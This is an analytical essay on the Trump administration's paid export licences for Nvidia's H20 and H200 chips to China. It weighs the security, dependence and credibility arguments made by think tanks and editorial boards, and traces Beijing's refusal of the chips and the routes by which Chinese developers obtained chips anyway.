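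A government that treats risk as a matter of degree can reasonably accept some of it in return for something else. *Trump's Political Tax on Nvidia Chips to China*, published by the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, suggested that access to China's rare earths could offset some added danger from the H20, and said the administration should be weighing that kind of trade-off.

The 15% rate does not reliably reflect the security risk of a sale. Trump did set a higher rate for the more powerful H200 (25%) than for the H20 (15%), but he lowered the H20's rate from 20% because Huang asked, although the chip's risk had not changed. The rate is also the same for every buyer. On a $10 million order, Nvidia would owe $1.5 million whether the customer ran a video app or supplied the Chinese army. BIS can distinguish between those customers by screening them, limiting quantities or refusing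 the sale.

The charge also gives the government a financial interest in its own licensing decisions. Gresser expected officials to be tempted to approve risky sales that brought in money and to hold up safe ones from companies that wouldn't pay. The second problem did not arise with the H20, since Nvidia got its licences and, according to its general counsel, paid nothing. But two days after Trump confirmed the deal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration now had "the model and the beta test" and asked, "why not expand it?" He hoped to use the same formula in other industries, so it can't have had much to do with the particular risks of the H20.

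### The case for selling

Defenders of the sales thought that selling the chips was good for the United States with or without the payment. They mostly didn't claim that the payment made the sales safe.

Part of their case was that the H20 is old and weak. Trump called it obsolete, and Lutnick called it Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. The American Action Forum put its computing power at 15% of the H100's. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, disagreed in The Free Press' *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (2025). They wrote that H20s were instrumental in the model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek shocked the world with in January 2025, and that an executive at the Chinese technology company Tencent had expected the April ban to widen America's lead. Both sides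 may be right, since computing power is only one measure of a chip, and the April rule had singled out the H20's memory and interconnect bandwidth.

Lutnick made the more ambitious argument for selling China enough chips that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack." Aaron Ginn, who runs an AI data-centre company, explained how this might work. Nvidia's chips run on CUDA, its programming platform, and developers who have built everything on CUDA can't easily move to Huawei. In *Don’t Surrender China’s AI Market*, Ginn (2025) compared Chinese buyers to PlayStation owners, who don't become Sony by buying the console. He also argued that American restrictions had given Huawei its first customers.

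Huang has made the same argument for years. In May 2025 he called export control "a failure" and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% since Biden took office (Dyos, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, 2025). A week later, he told investors that US policy wrongly assumed China could not make AI chips (Fortune, 2025). He had a large financial stake, having described China as a "$50 billion opportunity" (Axios, *Trump's drag on corporate America*, 2025).

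*How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank with less to gain, made a more careful version of the argument. It recommended selling China highly capable chips while holding back the best ones. It predicted that a shortage would draw more Chinese investment into Huawei, which already sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If Huawei's AI chips became nearly as good as Nvidia's, customers there would have good reason to buy their data centres from Huawei too. Bessent similarly worried about a Huawei "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

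These arguments are hard to reconcile, because a chip too weak to matter is also unlikely to make anyone dependent on it. Brookings avoids the problem by accepting that the chips are useful and relying on the gap between them and the best American chips, but someone then has to keep deciding how wide that gap should be.

None of this explains why the government should charge 15%. If the goal is to keep Chinese developers on American chips, making those chips more expensive than Huawei's works against it. In a letter to the Journal, which a reader copied into the forum thread *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn’t stop China’s AI progress*, Ginn defended the payment only as a return of revenue "to the American people."

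### The board's security case

The Journal's editorial board made its own security case on December 10, 2025, after Trump agreed to allow H200 sales to China. It attributed America's lead in AI largely to computing power. Most estimates put China's best chips 18 to 24 months behind Nvidia's, though the board acknowledged disagreement about the gap. It concluded that Xi Jinping wanted H200s so that DeepSeek and others could catch up with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

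The board also thought the sales would hurt American AI developers, whose biggest problem was a shortage of computing power. Trump had written that Nvidia's American customers were already moving to its newer Blackwell chips and would soon have its next generation, Rubin. The board answered that these customers were buying any chips they could get. OpenAI had just made a deal with AMD, and Meta was looking to buy from Google, a competitor. This is good evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show that each H200 sold to China means one fewer chip for an American company. That depends on whether the H200 and the newer chips compete for the same factory capacity and parts, which the editorial did not discuss. When Pottinger and Tobin raised the same concern about the H20 in August, they wrote only that production for China "could" constrain American supply.

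The board did better against the dependence argument. It pointed out that Beijing was not subsidising Chinese chipmakers to keep relying on American ones, and that nothing would stop it from ordering DeepSeek to switch once Chinese chips improved. Ginn's PlayStation owner stays with Sony because switching is a nuisance, but a Chinese company may have to switch anyway if the government insists. Pottinger and Tobin had made this point in their August letter to The Wall Street Journal. In their Free Press article, they cited the precedent of Nortel and Lucent, Western telecoms companies that bet heavily on China and were displaced by Chinese firms such as Huawei that had absorbed their expertise.

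In the same week that Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China, the Justice Department announced charges against Chinese businessmen for allegedly smuggling it. Prosecutors described the chips as having both civilian and military uses, and the board took the case as proof of their strategic importance. Governments can prosecute unlicensed sales of a product while licensing others without contradicting themselves, as they do with medicines. Still, it was awkward for prosecutors to stress the military value of a chip that the president had just offered to sell. Sellers can also argue that a licence does less harm to security if China is getting the chips through smuggling anyway. The board replied that the controls had worked well enough for Xi to still treat Nvidia chips as a high priority.

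Its last complaint was that Trump had got nothing for the H200 beyond "better mood music" ahead of a planned visit to China. Even the rare-earth concession the administration had claimed in August lasted only until October, a few weeks before the two countries reached a trade truce. That reversal is also a problem for the trade-off the American Action Forum had in mind, because the United States can't take back chips it has already delivered if China later stops shipping magnets.

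### How the critics differed

People who condemned the August deal disagreed about what was wrong with it. Pottinger and Tobin objected to the chip sales themselves. They wanted Trump to halt all H20 sales and block any future chip designed for China, and they devoted only one paragraph to the 15% charge. They would presumably have objected just as strongly if the licences had been free.

Free-market critics came close to the opposite view. The American Action Forum thought that allowing H20 sales could be sound policy but that the payment undermined it, by implying that officials either had exaggerated the danger or were ignoring it for gain. It worried that Congress would stop believing security warnings, including true ones. Gresser, at the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute, took no position on whether China should get the chips but wanted Congress to reverse the payment deal.

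The Washington Post's editorial board, in the piece iNFOnews reprinted, put more weight on credibility and favouritism. It thought other countries would no longer trust the United States to hold firm on export controls, and noted that special deals tend to hurt smaller companies, which can't afford the best lobbyists. Chatham House explained that this trust matters because the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea each control important parts of the chip supply chain. Washington had spent years persuading them to give up Chinese business on security grounds, which is harder to do while it sells exemptions to its own companies.

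In August the Journal's board was closest to the free-market critics, since in the published excerpts of its editorial it attacked the payment and not the chips. By December it mostly agreed with Pottinger and Tobin, though it still objected to the tax. The H200 is a much stronger chip than the H20, so the board could consistently have thought the first deal wrong in principle and the second both wrong and dangerous.

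The board took up the credibility argument in November 2026, when Huang returned to Nvidia after briefly resigning. In passages quoted in Political Wire's *Nvidia and Trump’s State Capitalism* (2026), it wrote that Trump was signalling that export controls were "notional" and security "subordinate to his political wishes." As evidence, it cited Trump's refusal to enforce the law banning TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The American Action Forum had used the same example in 2025.

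### Beijing turns down the chips

China's response surprised both sides. Within days of the August deal, Chinese officials warned companies in government-related work against Nvidia's chips, and a social media account linked to state television said the H20 was neither advanced nor safe. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher, told Gordon that private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent needed the chips too badly to obey. But in September China's internet regulator banned companies from buying the H20, as Leevi Saari of the AI Now Institute recounted. Because so few H20s were sold, the deal could do little to strengthen China's military or make Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia.

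The H200 followed a similar course, although its licences came with better safeguards. According to Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips*, the BIS policy of January 2026 required exporters to show that their sales would not affect supply for American customers and that their Chinese buyers had passed screening. Unlike a percentage charge, those conditions address the board's concern about scarcity and the question of who gets the chips. Pottinger told Congress that the administration was still on the "wrong track."

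The safeguards depend on how strictly BIS applies them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November 2026, citing three people, that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Two of the three said he sometimes told staff to approve sales over other agencies' objections (Stanciuc, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026)). House records show that BIS licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). If the anonymous accounts are right, something other than security was influencing the licences. But they don't show that it was the 25% charge. Trump's wish for good relations with Xi or Huang's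 lobbying could explain the hurry just as well.

Deliveries were still trivial in July but picked up afterwards. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. A 25% charge on those sales would be $600 million if customs valued the chips at their sale price. On November 17, Colette Kress, who was filling in for Huang as chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, although several big Chinese internet companies had received around 10,000 each.

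The board was right that Beijing would tell its companies which chips to use, but it probably overestimated how much Xi wanted the H200. Beijing seems to have let its leading developers have a limited number while keeping most of the market for Chinese suppliers. That weakens the dependence argument, which assumed China would buy American chips in bulk.

### Chinese chips and the other routes

Huang's claim that controls help Chinese rivals has more support. According to Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, Nvidia's share of China's market for AI-accelerator servers fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, when Chinese companies held 41%. The fall coincides with the American controls, but Beijing was also steering buyers away from Nvidia for part of that time. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, argues that Washington is creating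 the rival it fears, but also cites a $47 billion state chip fund that China launched in May 2024, almost a year before Trump stopped the H20. It's hard to say how much of the shift would have happened without the controls. Market share is also a poor measure of the quality of Chinese chips while Nvidia can't sell its best products in China.

Meanwhile, Chinese developers were getting Nvidia's chips in other ways. *How Jensen Huang Built the Backdoor Route* (Emont, Woo and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Journal's newsroom, described Chinese AI companies using smuggled chips or renting time on advanced ones in Malaysian data centres. Nvidia reported $12.4 billion of revenue from China in the six months to July 26, 2026, when licensed H200 sales had barely begun, so nearly all of it must have come from other business. Compared with these routes, the licensed H20 sales weakened the controls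 very little.

On November 16, the Commerce Department moved to close the Malaysian route by requiring licences for data centres there and in four other countries, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In *Nvidia*, written for the conservative magazine National Review, Stuttaford (2026) called the tightening "good (and overdue) news." The tightening counts against the bleakest predictions about the August deal, since the administration that had put a price on export licences was still willing to extend the controls fifteen months later.

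Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, told Gordon in August 2025 that criticism of the H20 deal would probably discourage further weakening of export controls. Four months later, Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China. Congress was slower to act. By November 2026, lawmakers were debating chip curbs as part of the annual defence bill, according to The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026), but there is no sign that they had passed them by early December.

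House committees questioned Huang for 12 hours on December 1 about chip policy and about allegations of a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. Huang, who had resigned in November amid the allegations, said he did not believe the woman was a spy (Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026)). On exports, he repeated that restrictions give Huawei a protected home market but accepted that the government should not allow every sale, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes all sales of powerful chips to China (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026)). Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes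 with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.
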